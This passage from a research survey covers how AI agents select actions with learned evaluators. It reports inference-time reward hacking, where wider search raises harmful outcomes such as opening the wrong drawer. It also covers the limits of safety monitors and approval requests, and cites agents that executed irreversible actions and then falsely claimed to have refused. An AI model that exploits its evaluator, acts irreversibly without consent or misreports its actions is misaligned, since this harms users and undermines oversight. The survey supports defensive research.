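A harmful mistake can become more common even while the agent succeeds more often. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this in *CriticHack* when they trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a learned reward model that scores camera images. Task success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When they trained the policy on the simulator's measure of task completion instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

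The effect also appeared on a physical robot. In 120 trials for each kind of training, the robot opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time after training with Robometer and 10.0% of the time after training on task completion. The original policy did so 8.3% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference between the two kinds of training is wide, from about 4 to 25 percentage points.

This experiment changed the policy through training, but the explanation for its result also applies to selection at run time. On average, Robometer gave successes a score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Most failures involved little progress and got low scores, which made the reward model look accurate. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time.

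Suppose an evaluator could predict the outcomes of five complete attempts by the original policy and pick one. The policy opens the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. If the evaluator always ranks attempts that open either drawer above those that open neither, but can't distinguish the right drawer from the wrong one, the robot will open the right drawer 47% of the time and the wrong one 38% of the time. Both rates more than double, but a developer who measured only success would just see a large improvement.

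The direction of the effect depends on what the evaluator confuses. In a cube-stacking task, training with Robometer raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in one arrangement, but eliminated this mistake in two others. Luo and colleagues had predicted all three results from the scores of the untrained policy's attempts.

### From robots to software agents

The mechanism also applies to software agents, because it requires only a list of candidates and a ranking with mistakes near the top. Wachi and colleagues found it in ordinary language models, and Kim and colleagues found that a weak evaluator can make a web agent worse with only five candidates. The gap between held-out accuracy and performance in search probably exists for software agents too, because benchmarks for web evaluators tend to leave out ambiguous pairs, much as the people who labelled the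 drawer recordings left close pairs undecided.

The robot arm's numbers are much less likely to transfer to web and terminal agents. The clearest increases in its violations came with 30 or more candidates, while most of the web and terminal agents described here consider between three and eight. A language model also tends to repeat itself, so 20 proposals for a web page may include only a few distinct actions. But small searches are not necessarily safe. In Bakshi and Bose's plate task, using the scorer trained on 500 pairs to choose among just four candidates already did worse than taking a single noisy action.

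Random errors in a simulator vary from one prediction to the next, so each new movement is another chance for an error that makes it look better than it is. But a language model that misreads a "Continue" button will probably misread it every time. The agent then clicks the button as soon as the policy proposes it, and considering more candidates matters only if it makes that proposal more likely or adds a different mistake.

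The robot results look too favourable for software agents. Khattar and colleagues' evaluator scored safety separately, so reducing its errors also reduced violations, from 10.3% to 4.5%. Most PRMs for web agents estimate only progress, and can rank a harmful shortcut first even when their estimates are perfect. The robot results are therefore evidence that more accurate safety predictions reduce violations, but little evidence that making a typical PRM more accurate would.

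An experiment on software agents would not be hard to design, because Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan already record safety violations separately from success in their desktop tasks. Researchers could use those tasks with a fixed policy and PRM, raise the number of candidates from 1 to 75, and count how often the agent deletes something it should have kept.

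## Actions that cannot be undone

When an agent clicks the wrong link, a tree search can go back and try another branch, and an agent without search can often find its own way back. Neither helps if the click sent a payment. The evaluator's score is one of several checks on most actions, but it may be the last check before an irreversible action is executed.

Suppose the evaluator wrongly approves 2% of actions. In one shop, a mistake puts the wrong lamp in the basket. The agent notices 90% of the time and removes it, which costs $0.10 in computing. Otherwise the user pays $60 for a lamp that can't be returned. In another shop, the same mistake orders the lamp immediately, so the user always pays the $60.

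| | Wrong lamp in the basket | Wrong lamp ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the mistake | 2% | 2% |
| Average cost of a mistake | 0.9 × $0.10 + 0.1 × $60 = $6.09 | $60 |
| Expected loss per action | $0.12 | $1.20 |

The second shop would need an evaluator that is wrong only 0.2% of the time to match the first. The gap widens if the agent notices more of its mistakes. At 99%, the expected loss in the first shop falls to about 1.4 cents, but in the second it stays at $1.20. *Revisable by Design* (2026) states formally that once an agent has executed an unwanted action that has no exact inverse, no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensating for it.

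### What counts as irreversible

An action can be irreversible even when the software has an undo button. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a situation exactly: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A deleted public message fails the third condition, because people may already have read it. Restoring can also cause damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file after an agent's edit, they erased changes that someone else had made in the meantime.

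One study sorted 536 software tools into five levels by how easily their actions can be undone. The lowest level, with 62% of the tools, is for actions that leave nothing to undo, such as reading a file. The next two are for changes that the user can reverse exactly or with a small difference they accept. The highest level, with 22%, includes anything that delivers content to outsiders. These labels are drafts and are hard to get right. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, 75 of the new ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher. Much of the disagreement was over who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. An evaluator that scores actions before execution would also have to determine this.

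### How WebOperator handles risky clicks

The search in *WebOperator* doesn't assume that it can undo everything. It calls an action destructive if it changes lasting data, such as a shop's database or the browser's cookies, and handles such actions as follows:

1. Before execution, a simple rule flags most button clicks, and any text that the agent submits with the Enter key, as potentially destructive. It exempts links, buttons with labels such as "back" or "search", buttons that open a pop-up, and everything the agent does while logged out.
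2. The search puts flagged actions off while it has safe ones to try. The delay can end early if the queue is over its limit or holds more than one flagged action. A flagged action can then go as soon as it reaches the front.
3. After execution, the system checks the network traffic. A GET request normally only fetches data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change it.
4. If data changed, the search empties its queue, marks all earlier pages as invalid and starts a new tree from the current page. After a set number of such changes, it prefers giving an answer to making another.

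The last two steps keep the search from planning with pages that may no longer exist, but they don't protect the user. If the click ordered a lamp, the new tree starts from the order confirmation. Only the first two steps can prevent harm, and the second mostly affects when the agent acts, because the agent still executes flagged actions when it reaches them, without asking anyone.

The rule also has gaps. Some links change data as soon as the agent opens them, and many shops let guests order without logging in. Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may miss unconventional interactions and so allow irreversible changes.

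Only about 37% of the flagged actions changed data. Dihan and colleagues kept the rule simple to keep the search fast, and they suggest that a more precise rule would need a model to predict each action's effects. The 37% figure doesn't measure how many destructive actions the rule missed. It also doesn't measure harm, since many tasks require a change, such as posting a comment.

The PRM still strongly influences which destructive action the agent takes. When the queue overflows, the search keeps only the highest-scoring flagged action, on the grounds that executing one resets the tree and makes the others irrelevant. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old newsletters from a mailbox, and the queue contains a click on "Delete all", which the PRM scores at 0.8, and a click on "Delete selected", which it scores at 0.6. The rule flags both as destructive, but the search discards "Delete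 selected", the more careful action, because it has the lower score and the score doesn't account for harm.

### Rating the risk of a click

A separate safety evaluator estimates whether an action is risky, regardless of whether it helps with the task. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, built a dataset for training such evaluators, with 4,939 actions on 193 real websites. Trained annotators gave each action one of three labels:

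- SAFE actions have only trivial effects, such as following a link or typing a review without submitting it.
- LOW actions have minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding an item to a basket.
- HIGH actions have significant or irreversible effects, or involve other people, money or the law. Examples are sending an email and deleting an account.

The most important measure here is recall on HIGH actions, meaning the share of HIGH actions that the evaluator labels HIGH. The table shows this recall for familiar websites and three kinds of unfamiliar ones. The new domains were social media and entertainment, which Zheng and colleagues left out of the training data.

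| Evaluator | Familiar websites | New websites, familiar domains | New domains | Rarely visited websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted with the page's text | 41.2% | 54.5% | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | 20.2% | 21.1% | 22.3% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training | 83.2% | 90.2% | 66.8% | 86.0% |

Training helped the model greatly, and the improvement carried over to new websites in familiar domains, but the model still missed a third of the HIGH actions in new domains. Zheng and colleagues consider even 95% recall unacceptable where money or legal commitments are involved, because one in 20 risky actions would get through.

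They give no false-alarm rate, but their examples show how false alarms arise. The model labelled a click on "Checkout" as HIGH, although the click only led to the next page of a booking. An evaluator that judges a click by the button's label will block harmless clicks like this one and approve a click on "Continue" that places an order. In most of the tests, longer reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more accurate overall but worse at catching HIGH actions.

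### Checking what the agent seems to be doing

A WebGuard label doesn't depend on the user's request, so buying exactly the lamp the user wanted is still labeled HIGH. InferAct, introduced in *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024), checks whether a consequential action matches the request. It runs only when the agent proposes an action from a short list the researchers wrote by hand, such as "Buy Now" in a simulated shop.

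In InferAct, a language model first reads the agent's actions so far, without the user's request, and infers what task the agent appears to be doing. A second prompt then checks whether completing that task would also fulfil the real request. The task can be more specific than the request, but not less. Buying a grey bench with metal legs fulfils a request for a bench, but buying just any bench doesn't fulfil a request for a grey one with metal legs. For actions that can come midway through a task, a further prompt checks whether the agent is on the right track. If it isn't, InferAct alerts the user. In one case, InferAct was the only one of the methods compared to detect that the agent had chosen custom-sized blackout shades when the user wanted ones measuring 66 by 66 inches.

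Fang and colleagues report combined scores instead of recall and false alarms, but the counts can be worked out from them. These are for the version that outputs probabilities, using Llama-3-70B:

| Test | Wrong actions caught | Right actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated shop | 149 of 182 (82%) | 53 of 90 (59%) |
| Household tasks | 14 of 18 (78%) | 7 of 87 (8%) |
| Answering questions | 24 of 68 (35%) | 30 of 172 (17%) |

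In the shop, InferAct stopped more than half of the correct purchases. Most of its alarms were correct, but only because the agent was wrong about two thirds of the time. If a better agent bought the wrong thing one time in ten and InferAct's error rates stayed the same, only about 13% of its alarms would be correct. InferAct needs no training beyond tuning a threshold on 50 examples, so it hasn't learned particular websites, but Fang and colleagues tested its shopping judgements in only one shop.

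### Step-level checkers in 2026

Later evaluators check every step. Mou and colleagues tested their evaluator, TS-Guard, on three sets of agent logs. In the table, calls labelled controversial count as unsafe, and the false-alarm figures are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Test set | Unsafe calls caught | Safe calls flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ASB, domains not used in training | 94% | 4% |
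| AgentDojo | 89% | 7% |
| AgentHarm | 97% | 46% |

These are the best figures for any evaluator in this section, but the tests consist mainly of malicious requests and planted instructions, which leave traces in the text, and none cover unfamiliar websites. Other models did much worse on the same logs. GPT-4o caught every unsafe call in AgentDojo but flagged 62% of the safe ones. Qwen3Guard, a chat moderation filter, caught only about 2% of the unsafe calls. *StepGuard* (2026) has its model report separately whether a source of risk is present and whether the action is unsafe, which a filter can easily confuse. For example, an agent that reads a planted instruction and ignores it is still acting safely.

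Unsafe actions are harder to identify when the request is ordinary. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan had people label 324 proposed desktop actions as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. The best evaluator, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, classified about 79.9% of them correctly. Of the actions it labeled unsafe, 84% were unsafe, and its other scores imply that it caught about 69% of all the unsafe actions. It made no mistakes on actions from tasks without added hazards, but it was right only half the time on actions from tasks with them, such as the one about YouTube history.

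A checker's accuracy on its own benchmark can also overstate its accuracy elsewhere. DeAction, from *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), quickly checks each proposed action, analyses doubtful ones more fully, and tells the agent what to revise. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 84% accurate on the benchmark published with it. On Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's actions, it was 58% accurate and caught only 21% of the unsafe ones, while the same Claude model with a plain prompt caught 48%.

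Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also let the Gemini evaluator block actions during their 45 hazardous tasks. The agent finished 17 tasks unsafely without the evaluator and 15 with it. The evaluator turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. The reduction is small, and much less than the evaluator's recall on single actions would suggest. The evaluator was weakest on the kind of action that these tasks produce.

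Some checkers predict an action's consequences before judging it. *SafePred* (2026) does this for computer-use agents, comparing the predicted risks with written policies. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026) calls a prediction a "false-safe future" if it is believable but leaves out the evidence of risk, so that the agent goes ahead when it should have asked or stopped. Such predictions may be one reason why *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found no steady improvement in safety as guardrails relied more on predictions.

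### A weighted term or a veto

An agent with both a progress score and a risk estimate has to combine them. It can subtract the weighted risk from the progress score and take the action with the highest result. Or it can use the risk estimate as a veto, discarding every action whose risk is above a threshold and taking the remaining one with the most progress. The table compares the two methods using invented numbers, with a weight of 1 and a threshold of 0.2. Each cell gives progress first, then estimated risk.

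| Situation | Bold action | Cautious action | Weighted choice | Choice with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting old newsletters | "Delete all": 0.9, 0.3 | "Delete selected": 0.5, 0.05 | "Delete all" (wrong) | "Delete selected" |
| Buying a lamp the user has chosen | "Place order": 1.0, 0.3 | Return to the basket: 0.1, 0 | "Place order" | Return to the basket (wrong) |
| Finding a delivery price, with one-click ordering on | "Continue": 0.8, 0.02 | Open the charges page: 0.6, 0 | "Continue" (wrong) | "Continue" (wrong) |

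The weighted score lets enough progress offset a violation. In the newsletter example, a weight of 2 would prevent this and still let the agent buy the lamp, but nobody can know in advance which weight suits every task. If progress always lies between 0 and 1, a weight of 20 ensures that an action never outscores one whose estimated risk is more than 0.05 lower. But at that weight, the agent won't order the lamp either.

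In principle, the weighted score is the better method. If the risk estimates were accurate probabilities and the weight reflected how severe the harm would be, the score would compare expected values, which a fixed threshold can't do. A veto at 0.2 would allow both a 19% chance of losing a draft and a 19% chance of losing a house deposit.

Choosing the action with the highest weighted score favours actions whose progress the PRM has overrated, and an inflated progress score can outweigh a risk that the safety evaluator estimated correctly. A veto rejects any action whose estimated risk is above the threshold, however high its progress score. It can also reject every candidate, so that the agent stops, whereas selection by weighted score always picks an action, even when all of them are dangerous.

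Neither method helps when the risk estimate itself is too low, as with the "Continue" button. Wachi and colleagues' safety filter rejected any answer it flagged as unsafe, but a wider search still sometimes found more of the unsafe answers that the filter had missed.

A weighted term and a veto can be combined. *POLAR* (2026) looks for a sequence of tool calls that would reverse a proposed action and reports both a hard gate and a cumulative loss. It gives full credit for an exact inverse, less for compensation such as a refund, and none for an irreversible or external effect. No published experiment seems to have compared the two approaches on the same agent.

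### Asking a person

With a veto, the agent can ask the user about a doubtful action instead of dropping it. In Zheng and colleagues' design, the agent pauses when an action reaches a risk level the user has chosen, and the user approves, rejects or changes the action. The user may know something that isn't on the page, such as that they turned on one-click ordering a year ago. The agent has to ask before it acts, though. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

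Fang and colleagues tested how much a limited number of checks can achieve. GPT-4-Turbo, which had the correct answers, played the user and could review at most half of the tasks in each round. False alarms counted toward that limit first. In the simulated shop, three rounds of written feedback on the tasks InferAct had flagged raised the agent's success rate from 30.0% to 47.7%. Reviewing every task raised it to 57.0%, so reviewing at most half of them achieved about two thirds of the gain. However, the simulated reviewer did not get tired, as a human might.

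People who are asked to approve many of an agent's actions eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of this coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in an environment made for the study, and might have been more careful with their own files. An automated reviewer now checks the agent's actions by default, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test.

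Whether it is worth asking the user to review an order depends on how attentive the user is. Suppose a request takes $0.50 of the user's time and a wrong order costs $60. If the user catches 90% of wrong orders, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong order is above 0.9%. That threshold rises to 6% if the user catches 13.6% of wrong orders, and to 17% if they catch 5%. Unnecessary requests take up the user's time and may also make later, necessary ones less effective.

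Current rules would produce many unnecessary approval requests. If WebOperator asked the user about every action it flagged, nearly two thirds of the requests would concern actions that change nothing. Waghmare and Sufi applied their own rules to 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody was attacking the agent. The rules required approval 1,904 times, for about 22% of all tool calls. A much cruder rule, based only on whether a call reads or writes data, required approval 1,895 times, so the finer classification did not reduce the number of requests.

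Asking users to approve whole plans may work better than asking them to approve each action. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of the requests to run a single command. The difference suggests that people will examine a proposal when it covers a whole piece of work, although plans may just need changing more often. Approving a plan still doesn't authorize every later action, so a user who approves "find the delivery price" of a lamp has not agreed to buy it.

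## Ways to limit the damage from wrong scores

Vetoes and approval requests stop an action only if an evaluator or a person flags it as risky. An agent needs other protection against harmful actions that its evaluator scores too highly and that go unflagged. Some remedies change how the agent uses the scores, and others are meant to make the scores more accurate where the search relies on them. Researchers have tested these remedies on language models and simulated robots.

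### Softer selection

Best-of-*N* always takes the top-scoring candidate. Soft best-of-*N* draws a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores:

chance of candidate *i* = exp(β × score of *i*) / Σ exp(β × score of *j*)

The sum runs over all the candidates. At β = 0 they all have the same chance of being chosen, and as β grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-*N*.

Suppose an overrated action scores 0.9, a good one scores 0.8, and eight mediocre ones score 0.3 each. Best-of-*N* always takes the overrated action. With β = 10, the agent takes it 72% of the time and the good action 27% of the time. With β = 2, the agent takes the overrated action only 24% of the time, but it takes a mediocre one more than half the time.

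Khattar and colleagues tried four values of β on their simulated robot arm, with 75 candidates. They first divided the scores by their typical spread so that β would mean roughly the same thing for each kind of evaluator error. The table shows the value they highlight for each kind.

| Evaluator error | β | Attempts with a violation, best-of-75 → soft | Safe completion, best-of-75 → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
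| Arm responds too weakly | 16 | 7.8% → 5.2% | 48.7% → 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 8 | 9.5% → 7.2% | 47.8% → 52.2% |
| Wrong object positions | 2 | 9.8% → 8.2% | 44.5% → 45.8% |

These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose β on the same cases they report. The largest drop in violations, 2.6 points, has a standard error of about 1.4. Overrated candidates can't explain the whole improvement. With the arm that responds too weakly, soft selection reached 53.0% safe completion, while best-of-75 with a perfect evaluator reached only 49.8%. One possible reason is that the score covers only the next five control steps, so always taking the top-scored movement may lead to worse results later, even when every prediction is right.

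Soft selection can also pick an action that the evaluator correctly scored low. An agent that handles payments would therefore have to apply its veto before sampling an action.

### Finding the point where search starts to hurt

A developer still has to choose β, or the number of candidates. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that under fairly general conditions, which best-of-*N* meets, the average true value changes direction at most once as selection becomes sharper. If it rises and then falls, the developer has only one peak to find.

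Their method, HedgeTune, needs a sample of candidates with both scores and true values. It replaces each score with its percentile *u*, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. For best-of-*N*, the average true value of the chosen candidate is then

∫ *v*(*u*) × *N* *u*^(*N*−1) d*u*

where *v*(*u*) is the average true value at percentile *u*, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. HedgeTune looks for the *N* at which this stops rising. Suppose true value equals the percentile, except that the top 5% of candidates are worthless. The average is 0.45 with one candidate, peaks at 0.62 with four, and drops to 0.02 with 75.

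Khalaf and colleagues tested a similar case with 60,000 answers from a language model, making the score misleading only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, soft selection with the best β gave an average true value about 10% higher than best-of-*N*. They also trained small reward models on preferences with a quarter of the labels wrong. In cases where best-of-*N* eventually made answers worse, a tuned β kept quality at its peak. When higher scores always went with lower true quality, the best setting was β = 0, which ignores the score.

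The weakness of this method is that the calibration sample can miss rare scoring errors. If one candidate in 1,000 is harmful and overrated, a sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of containing one. If the sample contains none, the curve would seem to keep rising, and the developer would choose a search that favors high scores too strongly.

### Pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a rule that limits how far selection can favour any one candidate, however many the agent considers. It has a caution setting, here called *b*, and works as follows:

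1. The policy proposes *N* candidates and the evaluator scores them.
2. The algorithm finds a threshold *t* at which the average of max(0, (score − *t*)/*b*) over the candidates is 1.
3. Each candidate's weight is *w* = max(0, (score − *t*)/*b*), so those below the threshold get nothing.
4. The algorithm goes through the candidates in random order and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first one it accepts, or a fresh proposal if it accepts none.

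For the ten candidates in the earlier example, the threshold is 0.6 when *b* = 0.05. The overrated action then has a 60% chance of being chosen, the good one has a 40% chance, and the mediocre ones have none. When *b* = 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.21, and the chances are about 35% for the overrated action, 30% for the good one and 4.5% for each mediocre one.

If scores lie between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed 1 + 1/*b*. In the earlier case where one proposal in 100 is harmful and always gets the top score, best-of-75 takes a harmful action 53% of the time. For any number of candidates, weighting limits the rate of harmful actions to about 21% with *b* = 0.05 and 3% with *b* = 0.5. But *b* = 0.5 also makes the scores nearly useless. In the example with ten candidates, the good action would be chosen only 18% of the time, compared with 10% for a random pick.

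The formal guarantee compares the algorithm with any better way of choosing actions. Up to a constant factor, its shortfall in average true value is at most

√*C* × ε + *b* × *C* + ε²/*b*

where ε is the root mean square error of the scores on the policy's proposals, and *C* is large if the better way relies on actions that the policy rarely proposes. The number of candidates doesn't appear, provided it is large enough. The corresponding bound for best-of-*N* contains the term √*N* × ε. With ε = 0.05, that term is 0.11 for five candidates, 0.43 for 75 and 1 for 400, at which point it guarantees nothing about values between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-*N* really does get worse at this rate. With the best settings, cutting the evaluator's error to an eighth also cuts the pessimistic bound to an eighth, but it only cuts the best-of-*N* bound to about a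 quarter.

In experiments, the pessimistic rule helped less than the theory might suggest. Huang and colleagues had a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, answer three sets of questions, and used four reward models to choose among up to 8,192 answers. With the weakest reward model, best-of-*N* lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 5.6%, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. Across all 12 combinations of question set and reward model, the pessimistic rule did better than best-of-*N* in eight and worse in four, and many of the differences could be due to chance. The researchers also used the best *b* for each combination, which a developer would not know in advance.

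Wachi and colleagues combined the pessimistic rule with a safety filter. In an artificial example, 1% of candidates were unsafe but passed the filter, and their scores had much larger errors than those of safe candidates. As the number of candidates grew from 1 to 8,192, the chance that best-of-*N* chose an unsafe one rose from 2.3% to 99.96%. The pessimistic rule prevented most of that rise. The results with real language models depended on the reward model. With Beaver, the rule kept the rate of unsafe answers closer to that of a random pick. Skywork tended to rank safe answers higher. The rule weakens the effect of good rankings as well as bad ones, so 8.7% of the answers it chose with Skywork were unsafe, compared with 6.8% for best-of-*N*.

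### Several evaluators

Another form of pessimism lowers a score when scorers disagree. Bakshi and Bose trained five scorers for each simulated robot task and subtracted the standard deviation of their scores from the average. When the robot searched hard with 500 synthetic labels, this raised the return on the drawer task from 504 to 801, and the drawer opened in all ten runs. With human labels, the return rose only from 216 to 261, and the drawer opened once. On the plate task, the return fell slightly, from 436 to 406.

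Bakshi and Bose suggest the method works when search leads the robot into states the scorers overrate by different amounts. It fails when all five scorers give the same bad plan the highest score. Their scorers were trained on the same labels and made many of the same mistakes, so their disagreement understated the true spread of the errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, give a formula for how shared mistakes limit an ensemble. Suppose *m* equally good evaluators judge which of two answers is right. Each one's evidence for the right answer averages 1 with a variance of σ², and the correlation between any two is η. If the evidence is normally distributed, the combined judgement is right with probability

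Φ(√(*m* / (σ² × (1 + η(*m* − 1)))))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, the results are:

| Correlation | 1 evaluator | 5 evaluators | Unlimited evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 90% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 84% | 85% | 85% |

Five copies of one PRM trained with different random seeds are probably close to the bottom row when they score a misleading "Continue" button, because their input doesn't include the setting that makes the click place an order.

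### PRMs that estimate their own uncertainty

A single PRM can also estimate how reliable each of its scores is. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) found that PRMs for mathematics often overestimated the chance of success, especially with weaker policies and on hard, unfamiliar problems. They retrained the output layer on new rollouts to predict several quantiles of the chance of success. The true chance should exceed the 10% quantile, for example, nine times out of ten.

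They used these cautious estimates to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is log(0.05)/log(1 − *p*), rounded up. This gives five attempts for *p* = 0.5 and 29 for *p* = 0.1. If the PRM's estimate is 0.5 but the true probability is 0.1, sampling would stop after five attempts, with only a 41% chance of at least one success.

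This rule could be dangerous for agents. It searches most widely at the steps where success is least likely, and these may include steps where nearly every proposed action is unsafe and the agent should stop. Park and colleagues mention that a system could instead say "I don't know" when the estimate is too low, which would suit irreversible actions better.

Calibration by itself doesn't change which action best-of-*N* picks. Park and colleagues point out that correcting all the scores with the same increasing function leaves their order unchanged. The order changes only if some scores are corrected more than others.

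BetaPRM, from Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, makes such a correction possible. It outputs a success probability μ and a concentration κ, which is high when the model is confident. It learns from counts, such as 12 successes in 16 rollouts, and doesn't treat the resulting 0.75 as exact. The uncertainty of a score is

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

and a search can rank options by μ − λσ, where λ sets the penalty for uncertainty. Suppose one action has μ = 0.8 and κ = 3, and another has μ = 0.7 and κ = 50. Their uncertainties are 0.20 and 0.06. With λ = 1, the second action wins by 0.64 to 0.60, although its predicted chance of success is lower.

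BetaPRM picked the right answer from 16 solutions to visual mathematics problems 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points more often than a standard PRM, depending on the underlying model. A version that stopped sampling once the leading answer was reliably ahead used up to 34% fewer tokens than always sampling 16. Part of the accuracy gain may come from better success estimates, since the training method changed too.

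A change of policy creates a different kind of uncertainty. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) divides a PRM's error into two parts:

score − true chance for the new policy = (score − true chance for the old policy) + (true chance for the old policy − true chance for the new policy)

The old policy is the one whose rollouts supplied the labels. In the earlier example, a strong policy succeeds 90% of the time from the car site's advanced search form, and a weak one succeeds 20% of the time. If a PRM trained on the strong policy scores the form at 0.85 and the weak policy then uses that PRM, the total error is 0.65. The PRM's own error is −0.05, and the change of policy adds 0.70. An uncertainty estimate based only on the old rollouts would miss nearly all of this error.

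An agent can also report its own confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that the confidence attached to each step should predict whether the whole task will succeed, because several actions may be correct at any step. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that models cannot reliably identify their own errors.

None of these estimates would reveal a harmful shortcut that always passes the success check. If clearing the whole browser history passes the check in all 16 rollouts, BetaPRM should learn to give it a high score with little uncertainty.

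### Reweighting safety and progress

An evaluator that scores safety and progress separately may be more reliable on one than the other. Wang and colleagues fit the weights on such scores to a small sample with known true rewards. Their method starts from equal weights and adjusts them step by step to raise the average true reward of the candidates that soft selection would draw.

One test combined the scores of four small language models on grade-school mathematics, with weights fitted on 200 problems. When the weakest model, Gemma-3-1B, proposed the answers, 43.7% were right without selection, 59.4% with the best version of best-of-*N*, and 62.8% with fitted weights. When the strongest model, Phi-3.5-mini, proposed them, fitted weights did no better than best-of-*N*. The method can also give an evaluator a negative weight. In a separate test with multiple-choice questions, this made an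 artificial reward model that was right less than 40% of the time, roughly the rate of guessing, useful for identifying wrong answers.

Khattar and colleagues applied the method to their robot arm. The table compares the original and fitted weights, both with soft selection at β = 16 and 75 candidates.

| Evaluator error | Attempts with a violation, original → fitted | Safe completion, original → fitted |
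|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 3.2% → 5.1% | 54.2% → 48.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 5.4% → 4.4% | 52.3% → 53.9% |
| Wrong object positions | 8.5% → 9.2% | 45.5% → 47.7% |

Fitted weights helped most clearly in the hardest tasks near people, with the arm that responds too strongly. With them, the arm finished 43 of 50 attempts safely, up from 34 with the original weights, and attempts with a violation fell from six to two. But the researchers had chosen this group because wide search had done badly there, and fitted weights made the arm less safe when it responded too weakly.

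The weights themselves don't explain these results. Violations rose for the arm that responds too weakly, even though the fit gave safety more weight than progress, and fell for the arm that responds too strongly, even though the fit gave progress about twice the weight of safety. The fitted weights were also smaller than the original ones after scaling, which made selection roughly two to four times less sharp. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the balance between safety and progress from the effect of less sharp selection. Both fits used only three of the 60 cases, which may be too few to represent the rest.

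When the object positions were wrong, the fit gave safety a weight of zero, so a developer who used the fitted weights would have removed safety from the score. The true reward in the fit counted safety and progress equally, but the safety predictions were evidently so poor that ignoring them gave a higher average reward. Violations were also rare and subtracted only 0.1 points each, so avoiding them would have added little to the average.

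### Limiting search by measured accuracy

The methods of Huang and colleagues and of Khattar and colleagues leave the developer to choose how sharply to search. Bakshi and Bose calculate it from the evaluator's accuracy on the planner's own proposals:

1. Before deployment, a judge picks the better plan in each of 100 pairs of proposals.
2. The share *c* of pairs on which the scorer agrees gives an estimated correlation between scores and true values, ρ = sin(π(*c* − 0.5)).
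3. At every step, the robot estimates the spread of the errors as the spread of the scores times √(1 − ρ²).
4. It weights the proposals with the formula from pessimistic selection, choosing *b* so that *b* times the distance from a random pick equals the estimated spread of the errors. If ρ is zero or less, all proposals get equal weight.

The robot then executes the first action of the weighted average plan. Bakshi and Bose prove that if the estimated spread is right, this choice of *b* gives the largest gain that anyone can guarantee against errors of that size. The conversion in step 2 assumes that scores and true values follow a joint normal distribution. It works out as follows:

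| Agreement on the 100 pairs | Estimated correlation | Error spread as a share of score spread |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100%, so no search |
| 60% | 0.31 | 95% |
| 75% | 0.71 | 71% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 31% |

With scorers trained on 500 synthetic labels, the robot opened the drawer and slid the plate in all 50 runs of each task. Its returns were 840 and 959, or 94% and 86% of what the starting policy achieved alone. Hard search with the same scorers returned 611 and 351. With the human drawer labels, the robot did not search under any of the five calibration sets. On the hopping task, the rule returned 539, compared with 502 for the policy alone.

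On the drawer and plate tasks, then, the robot would still have done better without search. The rule prevents most of the damage when a developer doesn't know whether search will help, but it gives up some of the gain when search does help, as on the window task.

A hundred pairs give a rough estimate. If the scorer agrees with the judge 60% of the time, the standard error is about five points, and the estimated correlation could easily be 0.16 or 0.45 instead of 0.31. Using a lower, more cautious estimate of the agreement further reduces the losses but also reduces the gains.

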